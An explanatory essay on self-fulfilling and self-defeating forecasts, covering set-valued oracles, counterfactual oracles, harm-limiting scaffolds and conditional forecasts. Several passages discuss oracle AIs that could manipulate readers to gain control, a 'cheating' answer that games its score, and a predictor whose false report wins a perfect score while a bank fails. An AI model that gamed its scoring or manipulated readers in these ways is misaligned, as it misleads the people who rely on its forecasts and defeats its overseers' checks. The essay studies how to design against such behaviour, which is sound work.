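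Above 1, the average of a stable mixture can be wrong. In the bank run, an even mixture of 0.1 and 0.9 is stable, but its average, 0.5, is off by about 0.02. In the bank rescue, a stable mixture averages about 1/2, which is off by about 1/2.

Farina and Perdomo also show that mixtures have limits. In some cases, mixtures can come as close to stable as one likes, but none is exactly stable. In the bank rescue, for example, every forecast has a penalty of at least 1/4, and only 1/2 has a penalty of exactly 1/4. An exactly stable mixture would have to forecast 1/2 every time, but then every bank would fail and a forecast of 1 would have been better. The penalty also has to be convex, meaning that the average of two models never does worse than the two models do on average. Without this condition, there are cases where every mixture is unstable by at least 1/4.

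### A sentence about its own probability

Logicians study the same problem as the bank rescue using the sentence "The reasoner gives this sentence a probability below 1/2." It is true if the reasoner's probability for it is below 1/2 and false otherwise. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that handles such sentences in much the same way as K29 handles the regulator.

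A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day while a slower process searches for proofs. Each probability acts as the market price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if it is computable and no efficient trading strategy can exploit it, that is, make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

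Suppose a market prices a new sentence every day, and each sentence is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents. If the market kept pricing these sentences at 40 cents, they would all be true, and a trader could buy a share each day and gain 60 cents. If it kept pricing them at 60 cents, they would all be false, and a trader could make the same profit by selling a share each day. So the price can't stay a fixed distance from 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it converges to 50 cents. If the threshold is 80 cents instead, the price converges to 80 cents.

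Traders can't exploit the market by checking which side of 50 cents the price is on. Their trades must vary continuously with the price, like the sceptic's stakes in defensive forecasting, so they can't switch from buying everything to selling everything at an exact price. The program also relies on this continuity to find its prices, because the proof that there are prices at which the traders can't profit uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

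The program doesn't randomise, so someone with enough computing power to calculate the exact price can tell at once whether the day's sentence is true. If the price is exactly 50 cents, the logical inductor's sentence is false. Kusum's predictor, by contrast, eventually forecasts exactly 1/2, and the oracle's random answers determine the outcome.

The guarantee also holds only in the long run. The program has to learn the pattern from many such sentences, and the theorem doesn't determine the probability it will give to any particular one. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the program uses its resources inefficiently and that the known bounds on how fast it learns are poor.

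Once the program has learned the pattern, it can sometimes improve on its own later judgement. One example is the sentence "Tomorrow's price for this sentence will be below 50 cents." Today's probability for the sentence is close to 0 conditional on tomorrow's price being exactly 50 cents, as it should be, and about 1/2 conditional on that price being extremely close to 50 cents.

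## Answering with a range instead of one number

The newspaper could print a range, such as "10% to 40%", instead of a single number. Philosophers call a set of probabilities used this way a *credal set*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* likens it to a committee in which each member has one definite opinion.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes that oracle AIs should report such sets. An oracle with several self-consistent forecasts affects the world by picking one, and Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit this. Heitzig aims to remove that choice with a rule, fixed in advance, that always yields exactly one set. The proposal still lets the answer influence people, since they consult an oracle to act on its answer.

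### When a range comes true

To tell whether a range is correct, we need to know how people react to ranges. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the predictor announces the set C. If C contains only the number p, then f(C) is R(p). If C is empty, the predictor has given no answer, and f(C) is the baseline.

The obvious test is whether f(C) lies in C. Suppose the savers in the bank run react to the midpoint of whatever range the newspaper prints. If it prints "20% to 50%", they react as they would to 35%. The chance of a run is then about 30%, so the range passes.

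Heitzig shows that this test is too weak. It doesn't single out one answer, because "10%", "60%" and "90%" each pass alone and don't overlap. "Between 0% and 100%" always passes. The test also doesn't account for readers who pick their own number within the range. If everyone who reads "20% to 50%" settles on 20%, the chance of a run is about 16%, which is outside the range.

Heitzig therefore asks for *strong self-consistency*. A set C has this property if

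C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

In words, C contains every probability that people can bring about by acting as though the predictor had announced only some part C′ of C, and it contains no other probabilities.

The empty set is a subset of every set, so every strongly self-consistent set contains the baseline, which makes the condition demanding. In the bank run, "10%" is a correct forecast, but it is strongly self-consistent only if the chance of a run would also have been 10% without a forecast.

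### Building the set from the baseline

In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money arrives. For single numbers, the reaction function is

R(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The slopes there are about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79, so 0.1 and 0.9 are attracting and 0.8 is repelling. The baseline is 0.4.

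Ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls her chances towards the baseline. If a set has midpoint m and width w, her chance of success after hearing it is

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × R(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

To find the smallest strongly self-consistent set, the oracle starts with the empty set. At each stage, it works out the reaction to every subset of its current set, including the empty subset, and collects the results.

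| Stage | Set so far |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 |

The first entry is the baseline, and 0.31 is the chance of success after the oracle announces "40%". Announcing "31%" gives a chance of 0.23, and announcing "31% or 40%" gives 0.27. Heitzig continued this process on a computer, using a fine grid of probabilities. The final set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40.

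The single-number corrections 0.40, 0.31, 0.23 and so on approach 0.1 without reaching it. Heitzig therefore requires the set to include any value that its members approach. Otherwise the set would leave out 0.1, the forecast that repeated correction leads toward.

A scatter of points is awkward to print. If the oracle may report only unbroken intervals, its answer here is 10% to 40%. Heitzig proves that the smallest such interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction from the baseline leads to. The proof assumes that the reaction function is continuous and never decreases, and that people never react to a range more extremely than they would to some single number in it. The startup example doesn't meet the last assumption, but the result is the same because ambiguity only pulls the founder towards the baseline, which is already in the interval.

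The chance of success can fall outside an interval that runs from the baseline to the nearest attracting forecast, though such an interval might seem simpler. With a baseline of 70%, the interval would be 70% to 90%. But 70% is below the repelling forecast of 80%, so if everyone settled on 70%, the chance of success would be 67%.

### Why there is always an answer

Let F(C) be the set of reactions to all the parts of C, so that C is strongly self-consistent when F(C) = C. Enlarging C keeps all its existing parts, so it never removes anything from F(C). The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore guarantees that F has a fixed point that lies inside all its other fixed points.

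The proof uses all the sets C that contain F(C). There is at least one, because the whole range from 0 to 1 qualifies. Let M be the set of numbers that all these sets share. Since M is part of every C, F(M) is part of every F(C), and therefore part of every C. So F(M) is part of M. It follows that F(F(M)) is part of F(M), which makes F(M) one of the sets C. M is therefore part of F(M), and the two are equal.

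This argument doesn't use continuity. Similar reasoning showed earlier that if R never falls, a self-consistent forecast exists however many jumps R has, but that result depended on people reacting in the same direction as the forecast. Here the property comes from the way F collects reactions, so it holds even if people do the opposite of what they hear or switch abruptly at a cutoff. The answer is never empty, since it contains the baseline, and if nobody reacts, it is just the true probability.

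Continuity matters more for computing the set. If f is continuous, the stages get arbitrarily close to the answer. Without continuity, even infinitely many stages may not reach it, and the construction then has to continue past them. A practical oracle could round the ends of its range outwards, for instance to whole percentages. This leaves only finitely many possible ranges, so the process has to stop.

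### Which forecasts end up in the range

The smallest set for the startup contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9, although either would come true if the oracle announced it. The baseline of 0.4 is below 0.8, so the corrections lead down to 0.1 and never reach 0.8 or 0.9.

Heitzig also defines an *even-handed* set, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. In the startup example, this set is the interval from 10% to 90%. It treats the possible forecasts alike, but it is much less precise.

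Heitzig argues that the higher forecasts can be left out because someone who honestly starts from the baseline won't reach them. This is reasonable if the baseline is well known and far from any boundary. In the bank run, the boundary is at 60%. If savers react to midpoints, the smallest interval is 10% to 59% for a baseline of 59%, and 61% to 90% for a baseline of 61%. The first interval leads to a 29% chance of a run and the second to a 78% chance. The newspaper is unlikely to know its baseline precisely enough to tell 59% from 61%.

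A range also influences people, sometimes for the worse. If the newspaper prints a range of 10% to 90%, the chance of a run is about 48%. If it printed "10%" instead, the forecast would also be accurate, and the chance of a run would stay at 10%.

The founder has a 22% chance of success after hearing "10% to 40%", a 41% chance after "10% to 90%", and a 90% chance after "90%". Heitzig calls the choice between the smallest and even-handed sets "a real modelling decision". The designers now make this decision instead of the oracle, and here it nearly doubles the founder's chance of success. Their choice favours some outcomes over others, as do the rules for choosing a single forecast.

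### A range for the bank rescue

Now suppose the regulator in the bank rescue steps in if the midpoint of the published range is above 1/2. The set must contain the baseline, which is 1. Announcing "100%" prompts a rescue and makes the probability of failure 0, so the set must also contain 0. Announcing "0%" leads to failure, and so does announcing both numbers, because their midpoint, 1/2, isn't high enough for a rescue. In both cases the probability of failure is 1, which is already in the set, so the answer is {0, 1}.

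So a strongly self-consistent answer exists even though no single number is self-consistent. But the only such answer the newspaper can print is that the bank's chance of failing is either 0% or 100%. If it has to print an interval, the interval must be "0% to 100%". The two-number answer is slightly more informative, because it rules out any uncertainty once the forecast is out. Neither answer helps a saver decide whether to withdraw her money.

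The outcome depends on how the regulator reads the range. Under the midpoint rule, the bank fails, but a more cautious regulator who acts on the highest number would rescue it. The construction gives {0, 1} for both regulators, so the newspaper would print the same forecast whether the bank is about to fail or be saved.

Small changes to the example can also have odd effects. Suppose a rescue fails 10% of the time. The set becomes {0.1, 1}, with a midpoint of 0.55, so the midpoint regulator steps in and the chance of failure is only 10%. With perfectly reliable rescues, publishing the set made failure certain. The savers are therefore much safer with the less reliable regulator, but only because the midpoint has moved past the cutoff.

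The rule can produce a range even when a single number would be correct. In the softened rescue, where the regulator responds gradually, a forecast of 50% is exactly right. But the baseline is still 1, so the smallest set is {0, 0.5, 1}, and the smallest interval is again 0% to 100%. A designer who wants useful forecasts should use a range only after checking that no acceptable single number exists.

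### Opinions that undermine themselves

The set {0, 1} also appears in work on rational belief. Michael Caie's "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013) describes a man named Hiro and a sentence S, which states that Hiro's credence in S is below 1/2. Any precise credence Hiro adopts in S gives him a reason to change it. Logical inductors face sentences of the same kind.

*Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen, 2021) sets out Caie's argument that this brings two plausible rules into conflict. The first is that credences should obey the laws of probability, so Hiro's credences in S and in its negation should add up to 1. The second is that a rational person can tell what he believes. Under this rule, if Hiro's credence in S is at least 1/2, he should be more than 50% confident that it is, and if it isn't, he should be more than 50% confident that it isn't.

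Suppose Hiro's credence in S is below 1/2. By the second rule, he is more than 50% confident that it is below 1/2. But that claim is S, so his credence in S is above 1/2, which is a contradiction. His credence in S must therefore be at least 1/2. By the second rule again, he is more than 50% confident that it is at least 1/2, which is the negation of S. His credences in S and its negation then add up to more than 1.

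Caie gives up the first rule and supports this with an argument from accuracy. Under the squared penalty, Hiro does best if he is 50% confident that S is true and also certain that it is false. S is then false, so his credence in its negation is exactly right and his credence in S is off by 1/2.

In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) argues against judging credences this way. The standard can require people to have negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent sentences, and its results depend on how one measures inaccuracy. On Konek and Levinstein's distinction, 1/2 may be the most accurate credence in S for Hiro to adopt, but once he has it, he can see it doesn't fit the world.

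### Believing a set of probabilities

Campbell-Moore's alternative lets Hiro's opinion be a set of numbers. Each number in the set is replaced with the credence that would be correct if Hiro's credence were that number. The set is stable if these replacements give back the same set. If Hiro's credence were 0, the correct credence would be 1, and if it were 1, the correct credence would be 0. So {0, 1} is stable, although neither number is stable alone.

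Campbell-Moore presents this as a new reason to accept imprecise credences, which people usually defend on grounds such as vague evidence or the limits of human psychology. In a later talk, *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios* (2018), Campbell-Moore recommends imprecise probabilities when any opinion a person adopts would give them a reason to change it.

This method can also leave more than one answer. Suppose a gymnast will manage a handstand exactly if her credence that she will is at least 1/2. Then {0}, {1} and {0, 1} are all stable under Campbell-Moore's test, which uses only the individual numbers in a set. Heitzig's test also uses combinations of those numbers and the empty set, which serves as a no-forecast baseline. This baseline settles the gymnast's case, because if she would fail without a forecast, the smallest stable set is {0}.

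The two approaches also differ about intervals. Campbell-Moore advises against filling in the gap between 0 and 1. In Hiro's case, 0.3 doesn't look best whichever number one adopts, so adding it would break the pattern in which each number in the set looks best if one adopts some number in the set. Heitzig's interval version gives up this pattern to get simpler answers. When the newspaper prints "0% to 100%" in the bank rescue, the range includes 30%, although no reading of the range would give the bank a 30% chance of failing.

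### The liar paradox

These sets come from work on the liar paradox, which concerns sentences such as "This sentence is not true." If the sentence is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't true, then it is. In 1975 Saul Kripke proposed a theory that starts with no sentences classified as true or false. It then classifies those whose truth or falsity follows from the facts and from the sentences already classified. The list of classified sentences only grows, so it eventually reaches a fixed point, for much the same reason that Heitzig's set does, and the liar sentence is still unclassified when it does.

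*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) applies Kripke's method to sentences about their own probabilities, some of which receive only a range of values. The 2016 thesis uses a variant that considers many permissible interpretations of a language at once, and so arrives at sets such as {0, 1}. *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021) applies the same kind of theory to rational credences and finds indeterminate states that don't undermine themselves.

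Answers to the liar paradox that appeal to indeterminacy face a well-known problem called *revenge*, in which someone uses the answer to construct a new paradox. Bowen argues that Hiro should suspend judgement about S, and treats a set of credences as a definite form of suspended judgement. But one can then write a sentence about which set Hiro has, and Bowen recommends that this be indeterminate too. This leads to further sentences and further levels of indeterminacy.

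Campbell-Moore credits Jack Spencer with a related objection. If Hiro's state of mind is the whole set {0, 1}, he should be able to recognise this by introspection, and the original conflict may return.

The bank rescue illustrates the objection. The newspaper knows that it will print {0, 1} and that the regulator will then do nothing, so it can be certain that the bank will fail. The set therefore doesn't describe the newspaper's beliefs well, but it is correct to print because it contains 1. Nor can a revenge case make every published range wrong, since the range from 0 to 1 contains the true probability whatever the regulator does. The objection is therefore more serious for a theory of rational belief than for a publisher of forecasts, although the newspaper is still withholding what it knows.

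### Learning how people react to ranges

To build the set, an oracle needs f(C) for many sets it will never announce. Even if it reports only intervals with whole-number percentages at each end, there are 5,151 of them. Each day's outcome shows only how people reacted to the range the oracle printed. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate their reactions to the others. A newspaper that always prints "0% to 100%" never observes what would happen if it printed "100%", although its answer depends on this. To find out, it would have to print forecasts it expects to be wrong.

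Rewarding a predictor for reporting a good range is also hard. If it earned a point whenever the true probability fell inside its range, it could always report 0% to 100%. Heitzig avoids this by never scoring the range. One program estimates a single probability f(C) for each set C that the oracle might announce, and a separate search uses these estimates to build the answer. Once the oracle has announced a set and the outcome is known, an ordinary proper scoring rule can grade the program's estimate for that set.

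This division resembles the one Bengio and colleagues make between a predictor and its scaffold. Heitzig suggests that the scaffold could choose the smallest set, a rule that would need no judgement about which outcome is better. But the program's estimates still determine which range the search finds, so training must not reward an estimate for leading to a range that makes the event easier to predict.

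Someone who receives a range also needs a rule for acting on it. For safety filters that decide whether an AI system may act, Heitzig suggests using the highest probability of harm in the range. The filter could then let the system act, stop it or refer the decision elsewhere. This is sensible when ranges are narrow. But when ranges run from 0% to 100%, the highest probability is always 100%, so the filter can't distinguish a harmless action from a disastrous one.

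## Declining to answer, or answering as if unheard

A newspaper whose best forecast is a range from 0% to 100% could print no forecast and inform its readers almost as well. Philosophers have considered suspending judgement as a similar option for people whose beliefs would make themselves false. Whether abstaining helps depends on what happens when the newspaper prints no forecast or the person has no opinion.

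### The anti-expert

An *anti-expert* about a claim is someone who believes it exactly when it is false. Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* discusses an example from Earl Conee. A neurologist has watched many trials of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when they aren't. She then puts the device on her own head, so her brain is in that state exactly when she doesn't believe it is.

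Conee thought the person should suspend judgement about whether her brain is in the state. But she can tell that she has suspended judgement, and she knows that her brain is in the state if she doesn't believe it is, so it follows that her brain is in the state. If she draws that conclusion, she believes it, which makes it false. Conee answered that she need not draw it.

Suspending judgement works better under a milder condition, where believing the claim makes it false, disbelieving it makes it true, and having no opinion doesn't determine whether it is true. The bank rescue doesn't meet this condition, because the bank fails if the newspaper prints nothing, just as it does if the newspaper predicts survival. A forecast that the bank will probably fail saves it. Unlike the neurologist, the newspaper can know privately that the bank will fail, because the regulator reacts only to what the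 newspaper prints.

Roy Sorensen rejected Conee's advice in 1987. He thought it was too lenient to let someone withhold judgement on a claim she can see follows from her own beliefs. In his view, she should instead refuse to believe that she is an anti-expert, however strong the evidence. For example, she could suppose that the device is faulty.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish unreliable faculties, which don't track the truth well, from anti-reliable ones, which tend to give wrong answers. They hold that suspending judgement is the only stable response to learning that one's faculty is anti-reliable, and they prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably believe she is.

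The squared penalty gives a simple limit of this kind. If a woman knows that her credence in a claim is x, she expects a penalty of x(1 − x), which is never above 1/4, whereas someone who is certain and wrong gets a penalty of 1. So she can think her opinion is as bad as a coin toss, but no worse. She can still think a colleague is wrong nine times out of ten, and believe the opposite of what he says.

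Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, disagrees about real people, and describes cases where they become more rational by thinking of themselves as anti-experts. Raleigh attacks Sorensen's escape with an example that needs no device. Suppose a woman considers the claim "I am not in the total state of mind I would be in if I believed this claim." If she believes it, she is in that state, so the claim is false. If she doesn't, the claim is true. She can work this out by reflection, so she has no doubtful evidence to reject.

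Sorensen's advice wouldn't help the newspaper either, because the regulator's rule may be a published law, and a newspaper that refused to believe in it would only make worse forecasts.

### When every option is bad

If suspending judgement is irrational too, the neurologist may have no rational option. In *Epistemic Dilemmas*, Hughes calls a situation an epistemic dilemma when every option is bad from the standpoint of forming beliefs well. In the clearest cases, no option is better than the others. Hughes lists seven kinds of situation that seem to produce such dilemmas, including having compelling evidence that you believe a claim exactly when it is false.

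Another kind of case involves evidence about one's own reasoning. Amelia is flying from Tangier to Casablanca and works out, correctly, that she has enough fuel to reach Marrakesh instead. Ground control then warns her that she is probably short of oxygen, which can ruin people's reasoning without their noticing. In fact she is fine. The fuel gauge and her arithmetic still support her belief, but the warning supports suspending judgement.

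Some philosophers think Amelia should keep her belief, and others think she should give it up. David Christensen thinks both requirements apply and she can't satisfy them both, although keeping the belief is worse. Others wouldn't call this a dilemma, because they think one requirement takes priority. Hughes thinks the disagreement over whether to call it a dilemma is verbal.

A forecaster needs the ranking more than the label. Amelia can suspend judgement and land in Casablanca as planned, which is safe whether or not she has the extra fuel. In the bank rescue, the newspaper has no such safe plan, because the bank is certain to fail if the paper prints nothing.

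### What readers learn from silence

Readers may also draw conclusions from a missing forecast. Suppose a newspaper covers 100 banks, five of which are in trouble, and declines to forecast those five for fear of starting a run. It also omits five sound banks because it has too little data on them. A saver who notices that her bank is missing should raise her probability that it is in trouble from 5% to 50%.

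The newspaper could disguise its reasons for omitting troubled banks by also omitting sound ones at random. To reduce the share of omitted banks that are troubled from 50% to 10%, it would have to omit 45 of the 95 sound banks. If it never reports on troubled banks, it would have to omit all 100 for its silence to reveal nothing.

So a newspaper's silence may have a different effect from having no newspaper. In the bank rescue, silence could help. Suppose the regulator learns that the newspaper prints nothing only when no forecast would come true. If a bank would survive without help, a forecast of 0 would come true, so silence means that the bank needs a rescue. If the regulator then rescues the bank, it survives and the newspaper has printed nothing false. But if the newspaper is also silent whenever it lacks data, the regulator may rescue banks that don't need it.

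### Charging a predictor for silence

A designer could let a predictor decline any question for a fixed penalty, say 0.1. A predictor that minimises its expected penalty will then answer only if some forecast has an expected squared penalty below 0.1.

| Event | Lowest expected penalty | What the predictor does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fair coin lands heads | 0.25 | Declines |
| Rain, with a true chance of 30% | 0.21 | Declines |
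| Bank rescue | 0.25 | Declines, and the bank fails |
| Bank run | 0.054 | Prints 100%, and the chance of a run is 94.6% |

The predictor declines when an event is hard to predict, whether or not its answer would affect the event. It therefore stays silent about the coin and the weather, which it can't affect, but prints the forecast that causes the bank run. A predictor that prints only self-consistent forecasts would also answer in the bank run, since the self-consistent forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 both have a penalty of 0.09.

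Adjusting the penalty for declining doesn't fix this. If the penalty were 0.05, the predictor would decline to answer about the bank run, but it would also decline every ordinary question where the true probability is between about 5% and 95%. If the penalty were 0.3, it would answer every question.

The penalty for declining can also lead an honest predictor to decline while a dishonest one still answers. With the reluctant regulator whose cutoff is near 0.7, a predictor limited to honest forecasts declines, because the self-consistent forecast has a penalty of about 0.21. A predictor that only minimizes its penalty outputs 0.69, because the resulting penalty of 0.096 is just below the one for declining, and the bank fails.

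### Withholding forecasts that would do harm

In the Scientist AI design by Bengio and colleagues, the decision to stay silent depends instead on the forecast's influence. The scaffold withholds a forecast if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a named harm by too much compared with staying silent.

Suppose the limit is 1, and the harm is a bank failure in the rescue example and a run in the other. This rule then does the opposite of the fixed charge in both examples. If a run has a 30% chance without a forecast, printing "100%" would raise the log-odds by about 3.7, so the scaffold blocks it. In the rescue example, the bank is certain to fail if the newspaper prints nothing, so no forecast can make failure more likely and the scaffold may release any forecast. If it picks the number closest to self-consistent, it will print 1/2, which is badly wrong, and the bank will fail. If it picks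 the number with the least predicted harm, it can print 0.51 and save the bank, but that forecast is just as wrong.

The rule therefore needs a separate limit on inaccuracy if readers are to trust the forecasts it allows. The rule's effect also depends on how readers interpret silence. Suppose savers learn that the newspaper withholds alarming forecasts, and silence now leads to a run 80% of the time. Printing "90%" would raise the log-odds of a run by only about 0.8 compared with silence, so the scaffold would allow the forecast even though the rule is meant to prevent panic.

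Small effects can also add up. If ten reports about the same bank each raise the log-odds of a run by 0.5, every one passes, but together they can increase the chance from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat a limit on the total effect as a further condition, which designers must check or assume.

The rule relies on the predictor's estimates of what would happen after each possible output, including outputs the system never releases. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the design less technically in *The Scientist AI* and say that ensuring such estimates are accurate is still an open problem.

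### Forecasting as if nobody will read it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a predictor that always answers, but answers a different question. Their *counterfactual oracle* predicts what will happen if nobody ever sees its answer. They were worried that a very capable AI might choose its answers to trick people into giving it more control. Their procedure removes the reward for doing so:

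1. People ask about something that a machine can measure later, and the oracle produces an answer.
2. A random draw determines whether to erase the answer. The chance of this is small.
3. If the draw erases the answer, nobody sees it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule.
4. If the draw doesn't erase the answer, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

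The oracle can earn a score only when nobody reads its answer. The answer then can't affect the outcome, so under a proper scoring rule the oracle does best by reporting the baseline, which is the true probability given an erasure. There is exactly one such probability, so the oracle never has to choose among several self-consistent forecasts or answer when none exists. Because a random draw determines whether the forecast is erased, readers learn nothing about the bank from a missing forecast.

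Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody sees the predictions, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people see them, each company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of its predicted profit. The network learns only from erased predictions, and its error falls to zero on those but not on the predictions that people read. For example, it predicts 6 for a company that would earn 6 unobserved, and the company then earns 7.8. The self-consistent prediction for that company would have been 10.5.

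The design works only for questions that the automatic system can grade without anyone reading the answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone must still test the treatment when the answer is erased. People also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle when the draw erases the first one's answer. The first oracle could anticipate this, and would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

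Erasures also harm the people who go without an answer. In the bank rescue, each time a forecast is erased, a bank fails because the regulator heard nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model of the world. No real bank has to fail in this variant, but the answer is only as accurate as the model.

### Four oracles on one problem

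Armstrong later compared the counterfactual oracle with three other designs on a toy problem. Each oracle repeatedly predicts a number between −5 and 5, and the average outcome depends on the prediction. Two predictions, −2 and 4, match the average outcomes they produce. The first is repelling, and the second is attracting but has much noisier outcomes. A prediction of 2.5 is a "cheating" answer, which represents hacking the test or tricking people and gives perfect accuracy.

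The first oracle ignores its own influence and predicts the average of all past outcomes. The second accounts for its influence but may answer only in whole numbers. It tries each number for a while, then keeps the one with the smallest average error. The third does the same in steps of 0.1. A tenth of the counterfactual oracle's answers are erased, and it learns only from those turns, when the world responds as if the answer had been 0.

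| Oracle | Final prediction | Average outcome when people read it | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores its influence | 4 in 69% of runs, −5 in the rest | 4 or −8 | 16 or 9 |
| Whole numbers only | −2 or −3, about equally often | −2 or −4 | 1 |
| Steps of 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The oracle that cheats gets the best score, and limiting answers to whole numbers prevents this only because the cheating answer happens to lie between two of them. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an oracle with a short list of permitted answers a *low-bandwidth* oracle, and the hope is that the list won't contain a manipulative answer. They warn that two such oracles could still do harm if people combine their answers, even when each answer is safe alone.

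The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to give the cheating answer, which wouldn't improve its score after an erasure. Its published prediction is less accurate than the low-bandwidth oracle's, but much more accurate than the prediction of the oracle that ignores its own influence. The counterfactual oracle and the one that ignores its influence both learn by averaging past outcomes, but the counterfactual oracle does better because it averages only outcomes it didn't affect.

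### A forecast for a different world

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, one in which nobody reads the answer. Anyone who reads it knew when asking that this premise would be false. In the bank rescue example, the oracle answers that the bank is certain to fail. The regulator reads this and rescues the bank, while savers who believe the forecast rush to withdraw money that is safe.

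When the oracle makes a counterfactual forecast of a single probability, it prints the baseline b, and the true chance becomes R(b). The forecast is therefore off by R(b) − b, which is also how much publishing it changed the chance.

In the bank rescue, both amounts are 100 percentage points. In the bank run, they are never more than about eight. If the baseline is 55%, the oracle prints 55% and the chance of a run becomes about 54%. Correcting the forecast repeatedly from the same baseline would lead to 10%. The savers would prefer that, but a newspaper that wants to change little would do better to print the counterfactual forecast.

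Sometimes the oracle's influence changes the numbers but not the best choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle has answered. For example, naming the company whose shares will rise most may push those shares even higher. In the bank rescue, "Will the bank fail?" is not top answer preserving, because the regulator rescues the bank after hearing "yes", which makes that answer wrong.

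Yet the regulator benefits most from the counterfactual answer. It is deciding whether to step in, so it needs to know what will happen if it doesn't, and "100%" is the correct answer to that question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the more general point that people who ask an oracle to identify dangers want self-defeating predictions.

A saver needs to know how likely the bank is to fail after the regulator has read the forecast. If she knows the regulator's rule, she can work out that a forecast of "100%" will lead to a rescue and leave her money where it is. If she doesn't, the number will mislead her unless the newspaper explains that it applies only if nobody reads the forecast.

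## Conditional answers and warnings of instability

The counterfactual oracle predicts what will happen if nobody acts on a forecast. A newspaper can go further by printing a *conditional forecast*, which gives the outcome for each possible response. For example, it could print that the bank will fail if the regulator doesn't step in and survive if it does. Both predictions stay true after the regulator reads them because neither predicts what the regulator will do. They also give the regulator the information it needs to decide whether to step in.

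### When a conditional answer stays true

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example with the same structure. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 1/2, and distancing prevents the cases. No single forecast is correct, but the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct.

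A conditional forecast works if it affects the outcome only through the response it mentions, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster knows only which variables influence which, and the forecast does influence the response, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if both conditions hold.

The first requirement fails if savers read the newspaper too. They read that the bank will fail without a rescue and withdraw their money, which leaves the bank too weak for a rescue to work. The newspaper can fix this by adding a condition about the savers: "The bank will survive if the regulator steps in and savers withdraw less than a third of their deposits." But each group of readers that can respond in two ways doubles the number of branches in the answer, so ten such groups require 1,024 branches.

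The second requirement fails if the regulator has private information. A regulator that steps in after a calm forecast has probably seen something alarming in the bank's books. Banks rescued after calm forecasts are therefore in worse shape than banks rescued after grim ones, so the chance of failure given a rescue again depends on the forecast.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a related problem for AI models that answer by conditioning on a later event. If we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we infer that the treasure is already there. Similarly, learning that a regulator will rescue a bank suggests that the bank is already in trouble. Suppose 90 sound banks each have a 2% chance of failing, and ten troubled ones are certain to fail without help but have only a 20% chance of failing with it. The regulator can identify the troubled banks and rescues only those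 ten. A predictor that can't distinguish the two groups and relies on past frequencies will report a 20% chance of failure with a rescue and 2% without one. A regulator that took these figures as the effect of a rescue would leave a troubled bank to fail. A forecast for "if you step in" therefore has to describe the effect of stepping in, not what the news of a rescue implies about the bank.

### Why the bank run is harder

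Suppose a bank fails if more than 30% of its savers withdraw. A newspaper can print this, and it will stay true however savers react. But each saver still has to guess what the others will do, so the conditional answer only moves the problem from predicting the bank's failure to predicting the savers' behaviour. If the newspaper also forecasts how many will withdraw, savers will react to that forecast, and more than one forecast may be self-consistent.

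The regulator in the bank rescue doesn't have this difficulty because it doesn't need a forecast of its own decision. Conditional answers work best when the person who asks also controls the response. When that person doesn't, it can help to address the answer to someone who does. For example, if the government can guarantee deposits, the predictor can tell it that a run is likely if it does nothing and very unlikely if it guarantees all deposits. The answer then depends on one reader's decision instead of the decisions of thousands of savers.

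### Nobody sees the other branch

A conditional answer can be true and still be hard to reward, because only one branch happens. Suppose rescues work only 80% of the time, and the regulator won't attempt one it thinks is useless. The predictor receives the squared penalty on whichever branch occurs.

| Report | Regulator's response | True chance of failure | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
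| Honest: 100% without a rescue, 20% with one | Steps in | 20% | 0.16 |
| False: 100% either way | Stays out | 100% | 0 |

The false report gets a perfect score and the bank fails. Nobody attempts the rescue, so nobody discovers that it would probably have worked.

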